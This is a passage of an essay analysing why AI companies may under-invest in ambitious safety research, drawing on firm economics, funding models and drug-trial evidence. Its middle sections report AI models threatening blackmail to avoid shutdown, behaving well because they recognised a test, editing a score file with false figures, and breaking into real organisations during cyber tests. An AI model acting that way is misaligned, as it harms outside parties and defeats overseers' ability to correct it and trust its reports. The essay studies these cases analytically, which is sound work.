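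These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The researchers had set out to find what the model could put into words, and they found patterns that much of its reasoning depends on.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory called the finding a landmark, but pointed out differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of loops that keep information active (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A group of AI consciousness researchers thought the case for a true global workspace was not conclusive. Nanda reproduced some of the findings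 on a different model, which is stronger support than praise from reviewers the company chose.

After this success, it is hard to argue that AI companies fund only low-risk improvements to their products. But one success is little evidence of how many long shots a company supports, because companies seldom announce projects that find nothing. The work is also less risky than complete reverse-engineering. The method detects only ideas that match a single word or part of a word, and the researchers don't know what determines which patterns become active. It also had immediate uses in monitoring models for bad behaviour.

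*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already described how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which took part in this research, likes to pick an interesting question, follow its curiosity and use practical tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda's team considered Lindsey's team unusually successful and thought it had good reason to ignore some of the limits recommended for everyone else. If other companies reason the same way, they may give freedom to explore mainly to people who have already succeeded, which would make it hard for newcomers to start risky projects.

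### Findings that make a company look bad

The July research also produced results that were unflattering to Anthropic. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled email for an invented company and found evidence that an executive was having an affair and was planning to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models had sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The researchers found that patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model before it had written anything. When they suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which showed that its earlier good behaviour had depended at least partly on recognising the test.

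Anthropic also reported that, during checks before release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false figures.

Publishing such results shows that a company will sometimes reveal faults in its own products. But Anthropic presented these faults as proof that its new method could detect them, so the embarrassing disclosures also promoted its research. A fault that the company could neither explain nor fix would be a harder test of its openness. No one has measured what the disclosures cost it in customers or revenue.

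*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and effects after release, such as medical advice, persuasion, misinformation and copyright.

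Research of this kind is likely to produce results. A company that checks how often its chatbot gives patients false information will almost certainly get an answer, but that answer may give regulators and lawyers evidence against the company. Strauss and colleagues give this as one of the reasons for the gap. The breakdown by topic fits this explanation. Overall, the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies. The ratio was higher for misinformation (53 papers to 8) and lower for hallucinations and other errors (28 to 24), which make a product less useful.

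The gap is smaller than it looks, though. These topics made up only 6% of the universities' papers. Universities have no product to protect, but they lack the companies' records of how people use the systems, which makes the research harder. Strauss and colleagues also found these papers by searching for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' research (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

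Companies may know more than they publish. Strauss and colleagues found that companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and also that many of its researchers had moved to work on Gemini. For the first explanation, they cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, in which one employee alleged that the company had refused to publish a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same employee said that it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

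This is one anonymous person's account, and a wish to protect Gemini would explain only the first decision. If the account is accurate, counting papers understates how much research companies do on awkward subjects, because some of it is never published. Researchers who need publications to find their next job would also have less reason to start projects that their employer may not let them publish.

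### Tests that reached real systems

A company testing whether its model could help criminals break into computers has to let the model attempt break-ins, normally on an isolated network with invented targets. In 2026 the isolation failed at two companies.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed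 a fourth incident in September.

The tests showed that the models could break into real systems, but other organisations bore part of the cost. Suppose a test costs a company 1 and gives it information worth 3, but has a 10% chance of doing damage worth 40 to outsiders. If the company pays for none of the damage, it gains 2 by running the test, while society as a whole loses 2 on average. Better isolation that costs 1 and cuts the chance of damage to 1% would turn society's loss into an average gain of 0.6. It would also halve the company's gain, so a company that ignored outsiders would not pay for it.

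A company may do too much research that can hurt other people, or do it too carelessly, so doing less can be an improvement. After its incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The halt lowered the chance of another accident but delayed information about what the models could do. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how quickly the company could make the tests safe and whether it kept developing more capable models in the meantime.

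## Whether the agency and reputation explanations fit AI safety research

Put together, the economics of the firm and the public record on AI companies suggest an argument:

1. Ambitious safety research is high-variance, because it will probably produce nothing usable but could produce a large advance.
2. Firms avoid high-variance research, because they can't see how hard researchers work and because failures damage reputations.
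3. AI companies are like other firms in this respect.
4. AI companies therefore do too little ambitious safety research.

The argument also assumes that the research is worth more than it costs. If it isn't, a company is right to turn it down.

### Whose return is uncertain

A project that will probably fail is high-variance only if it also has some chance of a large win. Safety researchers disagree about whether their most ambitious projects have that chance.

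Even if a risky safety project could succeed, the company that funds it may not capture much of the benefit. Suppose a project costs 1 and has a 5% chance of producing a safety method worth 200 to society. Its value to society has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 44. If the company can keep only 1% of the benefit, its own payoff is 2 with probability 0.05, which has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.44. After paying the cost of 1, the company expects a small and fairly predictable loss. It would turn the project down even if it could monitor its researchers constantly and had no reputation to protect.

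Ambitious safety research may be high-variance for society but not for the company's owners. The researcher faces a separate risk, since she may spend three years on the project and have nothing to show a future employer.

The evidence that agency and reputation problems make firms cautious is stronger for the threat of dismissal than for risk-sharing. None of it comes from AI companies, whose spending suggests that they are unusual.

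### Hundreds of billions of dollars on uncertain bets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the whole year. Much of this pays for data centres whose value depends on how capable and popular AI becomes.

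Large technology companies have kept spending even when investors were unhappy. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter and that its shares fell by almost 13% the day after it announced its results. Investors were also worried about slowing growth in its search business, so the spending was not the only cause. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, but it kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026.

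Anthropic rents most of its computing power, but its commitments are large for its size. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for its share sale, the *Wall Street Journal* put them at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. That is about 13 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. (The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives the *Journal*'s figure as $475 billion, and thezvi's own total is roughly $800 billion.)

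A safety team might cost $20 million a year. Alphabet spent that much on capital investment every 52 minutes in the third quarter. A company that disliked risk in general would not take a risk that large, and a safety project is too small to threaten Alphabet's finances.

This is the strongest objection to the argument, though data centres differ from research in three important ways. A company can count the chips it has bought, so it doesn't need to motivate effort that nobody can see. It can also rent them out if its own research disappoints, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Finally, investors can see capital spending in the accounts. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, managers over-invest when investors can see how much they spend but not how productive the spending is. The same concern for reputation that makes managers neglect less visible work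 could therefore lead them to build huge data centres.

But the companies also fund uncertain research on making AI systems more capable. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building better models. Researchers' effort is hard to observe in that work too, and nobody knows how far the plan will get. Agency problems evidently don't stop a company from funding such research when the potential return is large enough. This agrees with Holmström's model, in which agency problems can make a firm reject a moderately better project but rarely one that is several times better.

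Narrower versions of the argument could still hold. AI companies might avoid only the long shots whose success they can't measure, only those they can't profit from, or only those that endanger the careers of the people who work on them. Each version implies that companies will neglect a different set of other projects.

| Explanation | Prediction | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| General dislike of risk | Few large, uncertain bets of any kind | Contradicted by spending on capability |
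| Benefits go to outsiders (externality) | Too little safety work of every kind, safe or risky, unless it helps the product | Mostly fits |
| Weak measurement (multitask problem) | Neglect of hard-to-measure work in both safety and capability | Fits for safety; little evidence on capability |
| Researchers' careers | Few long shots where outsiders can't judge the difficulty, and more from people with secure positions | Weak support |
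| The company's reputation | Suppressed bad news, with no special shortage of long shots | Mixed |
| Competition for staff and computing power | Cuts to safety work when the race tightens | Looser safety policies, but no documented cuts to research |
| Liability | Avoidance of research that reveals faults | Little sign of it |
| Ambitious work is worth little | People abandon it even when free to continue | Some cases, open to dispute |

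Several of these can be true at once, and a company's researchers may face different pressures from its executives.

### Benefits that go to other people

Many harms that AI systems could cause would fall on people who neither build nor buy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason why companies may spend too little on research that reduces harm. Its example is a system that creates intimate images of people without their consent, which harms the victims without adding to the company's costs.

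A company may under-invest even when its own customers bear the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses customers, but the supplier does not. The supplier chooses how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can also pay for further safety training.

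Suppose safety training that costs the supplier 1 would save the agencies 3 in total. The supplier benefits only through higher fees, so it does the training if bargaining gives it half of the saving (1.5), but not if it gets 30% (0.9). Tsoy finds that the supplier may therefore invest less than is best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. The agencies generally invest more than is best for the industry's profits, because a safer chatbot also takes business from rivals.

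Tsoy's model shows that a shortage of safety work can arise even when the work is certain to succeed. In the model, the cost of accidents falls predictably as the amount of safety training data grows, so the shortage doesn't come from anyone avoiding research that is unlikely to succeed. The paper deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

One way to separate this explanation from agency problems is to look at whether companies fund safety research that will almost certainly produce an answer but won't improve the product. If they fund it and neglect only the long shots, the cause probably relates to failure. If they neglect both, the cause is more likely to be who benefits from the research. The best public example is studies of harm after release, which are rarely long shots. Strauss and colleagues found few of them among the companies' papers. The companies' heavy investment in training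 on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, likewise suggests that the cause is who benefits.

That comparison has a weakness, because research on harm after release can also embarrass a company. A better test would count dependable safety work that neither helps the product nor embarrasses the company, but nobody has published such a count.

Externalities can also explain why firms would under-invest more in ambitious work than in routine work. Arrow expected inventors to keep a smaller share of the benefit from more fundamental discoveries, because the main use of such discoveries is in further research by others. A patch for one model helps the company that owns the model, while a general theory of how to keep AI systems honest would help every company once one of them published it.

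### Safety results are harder to measure

Capability research has the advantage that companies can test a new model on thousands of problems and count the right answers. If the old model solves 50% of a set of problems and the new one truly solves 60%, about 100 problems are enough for the expected improvement to equal two standard deviations of chance variation.

Serious failures are rare, so safety improvements take much longer to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses and a new method halves that rate. A company would need about 160,000 trials to get equally strong evidence of the improvement. It can't run even one realistic trial of a catastrophe, and a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

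This gap may be growing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about models getting better at hiding their objectives or behaviour. It said its ability to measure its models' alignment, meaning how closely they pursue the aims their developers intend, "may decline as a result". This warning matches the experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got a perfect test score partly because it noticed it was being tested, though prospectuses also list many things that will probably never happen.

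Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave scientific reasons for its move to practical tasks on which it could measure progress, but the multitask model predicts the same move. Delaney and colleagues similarly expected companies to be less interested in theoretical work on extracting information that an AI system has learned but leaves out of its answers, partly because researchers haven't yet agreed on how to study the problem.

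If weak measurement holds back safety research, it should also hold back capability research whose results are hard to score. For example, a company might neglect a new theory of learning while spending billions on scaling up existing methods. Looking for this pattern would be a good test of the measurement explanation, but companies rarely describe the capability ideas they turned down. The explanation is therefore plausible for safety research but untested as a general account of how AI companies choose research.

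The difficulty of measuring safety also can't explain why companies differ so much, because it is roughly the same for all of them. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers they counted, and they suggest that its values and history may matter more here than incentives that all companies share.

### Failed projects and bad news

Poor measurement makes a researcher less likely to be rewarded for success. In the earlier reputation example, a manager completes the long shot with probability 0.04 if she is able and 0.01 if she is not. If employers think the two equally likely, she has a 2.5% chance of a success that would win her a promotion. If employers recognise only a quarter of successes in safety research, that chance falls to about 0.6%, while failure does no more damage than before.

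A failure will also hurt her more if outsiders misjudge how hard the problem was, and safety researchers say that only a few dozen people can properly assess some ambitious proposals.

If fear of failure is the main obstacle, researchers with secure positions should take more risks than others. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic fits this prediction, since it has a strong record and unusual freedom. But a good manager would give better researchers more freedom even if nobody worried about reputation, so the example doesn't show whether fear of failure is the main obstacle.

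According to thezvi, one special share will give Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they have less reason to fear dismissal than most executives. Shareholder pressure is therefore a poor explanation for any caution the company's leaders have shown so far. The share sale will provide a better test. In Bernstein's study, going public did less damage to research where the chief executive also chaired the board. If fear of shareholders matters, Anthropic's founders should be able to protect its riskier research better than most newly listed firms can.

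Research findings can threaten a company's reputation, but a failed long shot usually finds nothing. A mathematician who can't prove that a class of AI systems is safe hasn't shown that the company's chatbot is dangerous. Concern for reputation should therefore lead companies to hide results and choose easy tests, but it shouldn't discourage long shots whose failure wouldn't embarrass them.

There is little evidence for this. Besides the anonymous allegation that Google DeepMind blocked an unflattering paper, there are complaints that companies restrict what former employees can say. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed off only after people criticised a similar practice at OpenAI. Such clauses could keep bad news private,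 but the allegation isn't about suppressed research.

Delaney and colleagues also point out that a company may design safety tests that its own models will pass, and that outside testers who depend on its fees may do the same. However, Anthropic has published unflattering results about its own models. Some companies may value a reputation for openness more than a spotless record.

### What rivals do to safety research

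Computing power used for safety research cannot be used to serve customers or train the next model. When a rival gets ahead, a company may want to move both chips and people to capability work. This would explain why the same company accepts huge risks on capability but limits the resources it gives to safety.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a race between two economies in which each side cares about its capability relative to the other's. Effort spent on alignment slows a side down, so both reduce it to the minimum they can manage. The model concerns countries, but two companies competing for the same customers would face a similar choice.

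*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of the mechanism. Participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain the pattern. An idealised game differs from running a company, but the result shows how people who don't especially like risk could still end up taking it.

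Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of harm to others. In the model, three AI companies decide what share of their computing power to put into capability research during the period when AI takes over the work of improving AI. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy them all. Each company counts only its own part of that loss when it speeds up, and moving faster also improves its chance of winning the market. In Gan's illustrative figures, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%.

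Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap in risk. The effect depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. These percentages depend on Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing companies put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the other forces can't explain. If companies race because they underestimate the danger, the contest's share would wrongly include that effect.

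Gan holds spending on safety fixed, so the model can't show whether companies cut it, but it does show how a race can harm slow research even without cuts. A five-year safety project would finish in time under the common limit, but would be less than a third complete after 18 months of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

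Time pressure could therefore explain why ambitious projects in particular are scarce, since many of them are slow. Competition for chips is a less convincing explanation, because mathematical work such as agent foundations needs very few. If chips were the main constraint, we would expect companies to cut large experiments and keep the theorists.

Public sources describe competitive pressure on safety work but don't clearly show cuts to safety research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, said that its safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to the website The State of AI. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher, notes that several companies adopted weaker safety policies than Anthropic's and that Anthropic later loosened its own. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow development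 unless the rest of the industry does too. These sources concern when companies will release or stop developing models. Showing that competition reduces safety research would require budgets or staff numbers from before and after a rival's advance.

### Liability and knowledge a company might not want

A company that discovers a fault and does nothing may be in more legal trouble than one that never looked. Whether this discourages research depends on the legal rule.

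Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would cause outsiders harm valued at 30. A test costs 1 and always finds the fault if there is one, and repairing it costs 10. Testing, and repairing any fault found, costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average and prevents average harm of 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the test is worthwhile for society.

| When the company must pay for the harm | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test |
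|---|---|---|
| Always | 6 | 3 |
| Only if it knew of the fault and didn't repair it | 0 | 3 |
| If it knew, or if a careful company would have tested | 6 | 3 |

Ignorance is profitable only if courts judge the company by what it actually knew, rather than by what a careful company would have found out. The second standard is harder to apply to ambitious research, because a judge can't easily say that a careful company would have invented a new way to read a model's intentions.

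Even a rule that always makes the company pay has limits, because a company can't pay more than it has. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Outsiders bear any loss beyond what the company and its insurers can pay, so liability gives the company no reason to prevent that additional loss.

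If liability were the main influence, we would expect companies to avoid tests and experiments that could reveal faults. Liability should not deter research merely because it is likely to fail, since a failed attempt at a mathematical theory provides no evidence for a lawsuit. But companies run many tests for dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic has continued its research on model organisms despite the legal risk.

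A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose its problems, since investors may sue if it conceals a known risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that almost a third of Anthropic's prospectus covers risks, including lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Companies that go public commonly include long lists of risks, so the length is weak evidence of candour. Public documents also can't show which experiments lawyers discouraged before anyone ran them. Still, the companies' published work gives little reason to think that fear of discovering problems is a major cause of whatever shortage exists.

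### Whether ambitious work is worth more than it costs

Companies may do little ambitious safety research because most of it isn't worth doing. If so, neither agency problems nor externalities are needed to explain their choices.

The record so far gives this view some support. *Have we already lost?*, published in April 2026, argues that ambitious technical research has largely not paid off. Its examples include attempts to completely reverse-engineer AI models, the Alignment Research Center's work on finding out what a model knows, a mathematical approach called singular learning theory, and plans for AI "scientists" that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. People still work on all of these, but none has had a massive success.

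One would expect four long shots to produce four disappointments. Suppose someone gives equal probability to an optimistic view, that ambitious projects succeed 10% of the time, and a pessimistic view, that they succeed 1% of the time. The chance that all four projects fail is 66% on the optimistic view and 96% on the pessimistic one, so after seeing four failures she should lower her confidence in the optimistic view from 50% to 41%. It would take 23 failures to lower it to 10%. Even then, her average estimate of the chance of success would be 1.9%, so a project that would return more than about 53 times its cost if it succeeded would still be worth funding.

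The four examples probably contain less information than this calculation suggests. Some may share an assumption about how AI systems work, so a single mistake could make several fail. And a project that needs ten years hasn't failed just because it has no result after four.

However, supporters can't dismiss every failure as bad luck. A detailed result can be much more informative than a count of failures. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course because of disappointing practical tests. Such results are a better reason to stop than the absence of a breakthrough. Supporters would have a stronger case if they said in advance what progress to expect after two or three years.

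The value of a breakthrough is also limited. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. Suppose a long shot has a 5% chance of producing, before the race begins, as much knowledge as about two years of ordinary safety research. Success would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 17%, so the project lowers it by 2.9 percentage points on average. Five weeks of ordinary research would be certain to add as much knowledge as the long shot adds on average, and would lower the risk by 3.5 points. The long shot does slightly worse because the risk can't fall below zero. It would be the better choice if it cost much less than five weeks of ordinary work, or if ordinary research could never solve the problem.

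Gan's own model has no such long shots. Safety knowledge accumulates at a steady rate, and putting five times as much computing power into safety makes it grow only about 1.6 times as fast. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of learning about safety as given, and proposes an extension in which companies choose how much to invest, with diminishing returns. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms decide how fast to develop AI, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. These models help explain how fast firms develop AI and how much total effort they put into safety, but they don't estimate the value of ambitious research compared with routine research.

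Safety researchers argued about that comparison online in 2026. One complained that jobs and funding are biased against ambition, and wanted more credit for people who had tried ambitious directions that failed. A critic agreed about jobs, because AI companies tend to move people onto whatever problems currently matter to them, but disagreed about funding. The critic thought the community was already too ready to believe in ambitious new ideas, and couldn't name an ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement. The critic also thought ambitious interpretability had done harm by occupying people who could have done more useful work, but was still glad some people had tried theoretical work, given what anyone could have known at the time.

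The researcher who began the exchange said the main disagreement was over how much more valuable ambitious work is, on average, than incremental work. That is a disagreement about expected returns, so showing that companies dislike failure would not resolve it. A grantmaker added that their organisation had recently granted about $40 million in a year for mathematical work of this kind, so funders were not refusing it altogether.

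Others doubted that incentives were the main problem. Ambitious research is harder to do well, and the people most eager to attempt it often have the least experience, so funders may be right to hold it to a higher standard. Trying to be ambitious can also make research worse if it leads people to ignore an interesting result because they can't yet see how it would apply to the largest models.

Several participants thought judgement was the scarcest resource. Ambitious proposals often lack early milestones, and one participant could think of only ten to twenty people they would want as assessors. Those people have strong opinions and projects of their own, which makes it hard to tell whether a funder that rejects a proposal is timid or has correctly judged it to be weak.

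## The case for separate organisations and what they cost

If AI companies neglect ambitious safety research, separate organisations could do it. A separate organisation has its own budget, staff and management, so an AI company's executives can't move the researchers onto next month's product. Whether this leads to more ambitious research depends on why the companies were neglecting it.

### Holmström's remedy

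Holmström saw two main reasons for putting different activities in one firm. Production and marketing need coordinating, and people invest more in equipment that only works alongside other equipment when one owner controls both. He thought neither reason applied strongly to research, because research teams start small and different projects rarely need coordinating.

But if research moves outside the firm, someone still has to supervise the researchers. People who are allowed to fail can stop working hard, and a supervisor who spends other people's money has little reason to be strict. Holmström's solution was venture capital. A venture capitalist specialises in judging unproven ideas and owns a large part of each company she supervises, so her mistakes cost her money. She often leaves when the company goes public. By then other investors know enough to judge it, and it may be making money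 from old discoveries instead of looking for new ones.

| Why a company may neglect the research | What a separate organisation changes | What it does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work competes for attention | Everyone does exploratory work | Somebody still has to raise money |
| The company's other results hide those of the research | Outsiders can see its results and spending | The results may still be hard to judge |
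| Supervisors have no stake in the outcome | An investor has one | A donor gets no share of the benefit |
| Bad findings would hurt the product | There is no product | It may need a company's permission to study a model |
| Executives want the staff and chips for the race | They can't reassign them | It has far fewer chips |
| The benefits go to other people | Nothing, unless its funder values those benefits | Customers still won't pay for them |
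| Researchers fear for their careers | Very little | A failed project still leaves a gap in their record |

Only part of Holmström's remedy applies to a non-profit. A non-profit's staff can all do the same kind of work and it has no product to protect, but nobody who supervises it profits if it succeeds. A grantmaker may care deeply about the outcome, but her donors can't easily check that she does. A for-profit safety company can have an investor who profits from its success, but that investor will prefer research that customers will buy.

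A small organisation can't pool its risks either. If it can afford three independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, there is a 73% chance that all three fail. If a funder supports twenty such organisations, the chance that all sixty projects fail is only 0.2%. The funder therefore has to do the pooling. If it renews grants only after a success, it will close most of the organisations it should keep.

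### When researchers should choose their own questions

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give another reason for keeping early research outside firms, one that doesn't depend on spillovers or risk aversion. Scientists value the freedom to choose their own questions and will accept lower pay for it. Universities offer that freedom and so can pay less than firms, which tell scientists what to work on, but some scientists use the freedom for work with no economic value.

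Suppose a scientist costs $100,000 a year if she can choose what to work on and $200,000 if she can't. Suppose also that, when she can choose, she picks the useful task 70% of the time.

| Average value of a year spent on the useful task | Net gain from a free scientist | Net gain from a directed scientist |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | $26,000 | −$20,000 |
| $300,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |

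Directing her is better once the useful task is worth more than about $333,000. Early research belongs in the top row, because a success is worth little when many later stages could still fail. That value rises as each stage succeeds, until the research should move to a firm, and Aghion and colleagues prove that it should never move back.

In their numerical example, a product needs eight successful stages and each scientist has a 10% chance of solving any one of them. If the first three stages take place in a university and the last five in a firm, the product has a 7.8% chance of reaching the market. If a firm instead takes over after the first stage, as soon as it can make any profit, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the next stage. However, the example assumes that academic scientists cost nothing, which makes the university look better than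 it should.

The evidence on pay is less favourable to the argument. Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern, which compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that jobs offering scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. If the gap is at the low end of that range, a directed scientist costs 25% more than a free one. Giving scientists freedom can then rescue a project that a firm couldn't afford, but only if they choose the useful task more than 80% of the time. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's comparison leaves out people who would never consider a company job, and that a firm also has to pay supervisors.

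The pay gap in AI is probably much larger. In an online discussion in 2026, one safety researcher guessed that a well-known independent researcher could earn over ten times as much at an AI company. Much of that gap must come from companies competing for people who can improve their products, so it doesn't measure how much salary researchers would give up for freedom. Because of the gap, a separate organisation can cheaply hire people who are willing to take the pay cut, but it will struggle to hire anyone else.

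A company could promise its researchers the same freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. But a manager can take back control at any time, and in their model she has more reason to do so as a project gets closer to paying off. University administrators don't share in the profits, so they have little to gain from interfering. A non-profit has this advantage only if it leaves the choice to its researchers. If its founder hires people to carry out a fixed plan, it directs them much as a firm would.

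Firms also tend to ignore unexpected side discoveries. A discovery five stages from a product may lose money at a firm's wages but be worth pursuing at a university's lower wages. Aghion and colleagues cite a study that followed 49 venture-backed companies from their first business plan until three years after they went public. Only one changed its main line of business. Aghion and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the sample excludes companies that never went public.

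### Small drug companies that carried on too long

High-variance research is worth more when somebody stops the failing projects. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, found that small companies with one main project were bad at stopping them. They studied 235 cancer drugs that listed companies had put into human trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had no drugs on the market and often only one in trials. A Phase I trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe, a Phase II trial also tests whether it works, and a Phase III trial tests it on a much larger group.

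| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 96 |
| Share that moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% |
| Share of the drugs moved to Phase II within two years that reached Phase III within three more | 34.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of the drugs moved to Phase II within two years that won approval | 28.6% | 8.5% |

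The early-stage companies were quicker to start the second trial and got worse results from it. Guedj and Scharfstein think their managers continued because stopping would mean losing their jobs or make their expertise useless. Suppose the next trial costs 20 and success would be worth 100. The owners should continue only if the chance of success is above 20%. If the manager also values keeping the project going at 10, she will continue whenever the chance is above 10%. An executive with ten drugs to choose from has no special reason to protect the weakest one.

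The mature companies took about three drugs into Phase II for each one that went on to Phase III, while the early-stage companies took more than seven. Guedj and Scharfstein cite another study that put the average cost of a Phase II trial at $23.5 million. At one trial per drug, a mature company would have spent about $67 million on Phase II trials for each drug that reached Phase III, and an early-stage company about $173 million.

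Having plenty of cash made the problem worse. Early-stage companies with large cash reserves took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Early-stage companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature companies to take a drug into Phase II.

Greater potential value does not seem to explain why the small companies carried on. Their drugs were no more novel by Guedj and Scharfstein's measure, and allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the results. Their approved drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for mature companies. That comparison includes only seven drugs from early-stage companies, and a large company's sales force may explain some of the gap. Large companies may also be better at running trials, which could explain their better results in Phase II but not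 why small companies were so eager to start it.

A safety organisation founded to pursue one idea has the same reason to carry on, and no regulator makes it run a trial that would show whether the idea works. A large grant paid in advance protects its researchers from being dismissed too early, as Manso's model implies it should, but it also lets them continue with an idea that has failed. An organisation with several lines of research can drop a failed idea and move its researchers to another.

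### Programme managers and grant committees

The US defence research agency, DARPA, handles this by giving one manager a set of projects and the power to end them. Its counterpart for energy, ARPA-E, copied the approach. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2017) reports that both agencies emphasise the autonomy of programme staff, including over which proposals to fund. Most public funders intervene little after making a grant, but *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or expand or cut its budget and timetable. A manager who ends a project still has the others, so she has less reason than the founder of a drug company to keep a bad one going.

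It is harder to show that this produces better research. One study compared start-ups that ARPA-E funded with other start-ups. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* quotes Goldstein as denying that the agency's high-risk projects do worse than safer ones. An agency spokesperson complained that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. ARPA-E's managers also chose which companies to fund, so good results could come from their skill at choosing rather than their power to stop projects.

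*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), by the US think tank IFP, quotes former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who credits much of the agency's success to its empowered managers. IFP also says studies have found that federal funding decisions are risk-averse even where the funder has a mandate to support innovative research. Both have an interest in these claims, since Prabhakar ran the agency and IFP wants more money to go to independent research organisations.

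A committee can become too cautious even if no one on it dislikes risk. Suppose one proposal has a 90% chance of producing something worth 2, and another has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20. The second is worth slightly more on average (2 against 1.8), but reviewers who score proposals on how likely they are to work will prefer the first. A programme manager can overrule the scores, which helps if she has good judgement, but does harm if she chooses a proposal just because she likes the applicant.

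### Where ambitious safety research happens now

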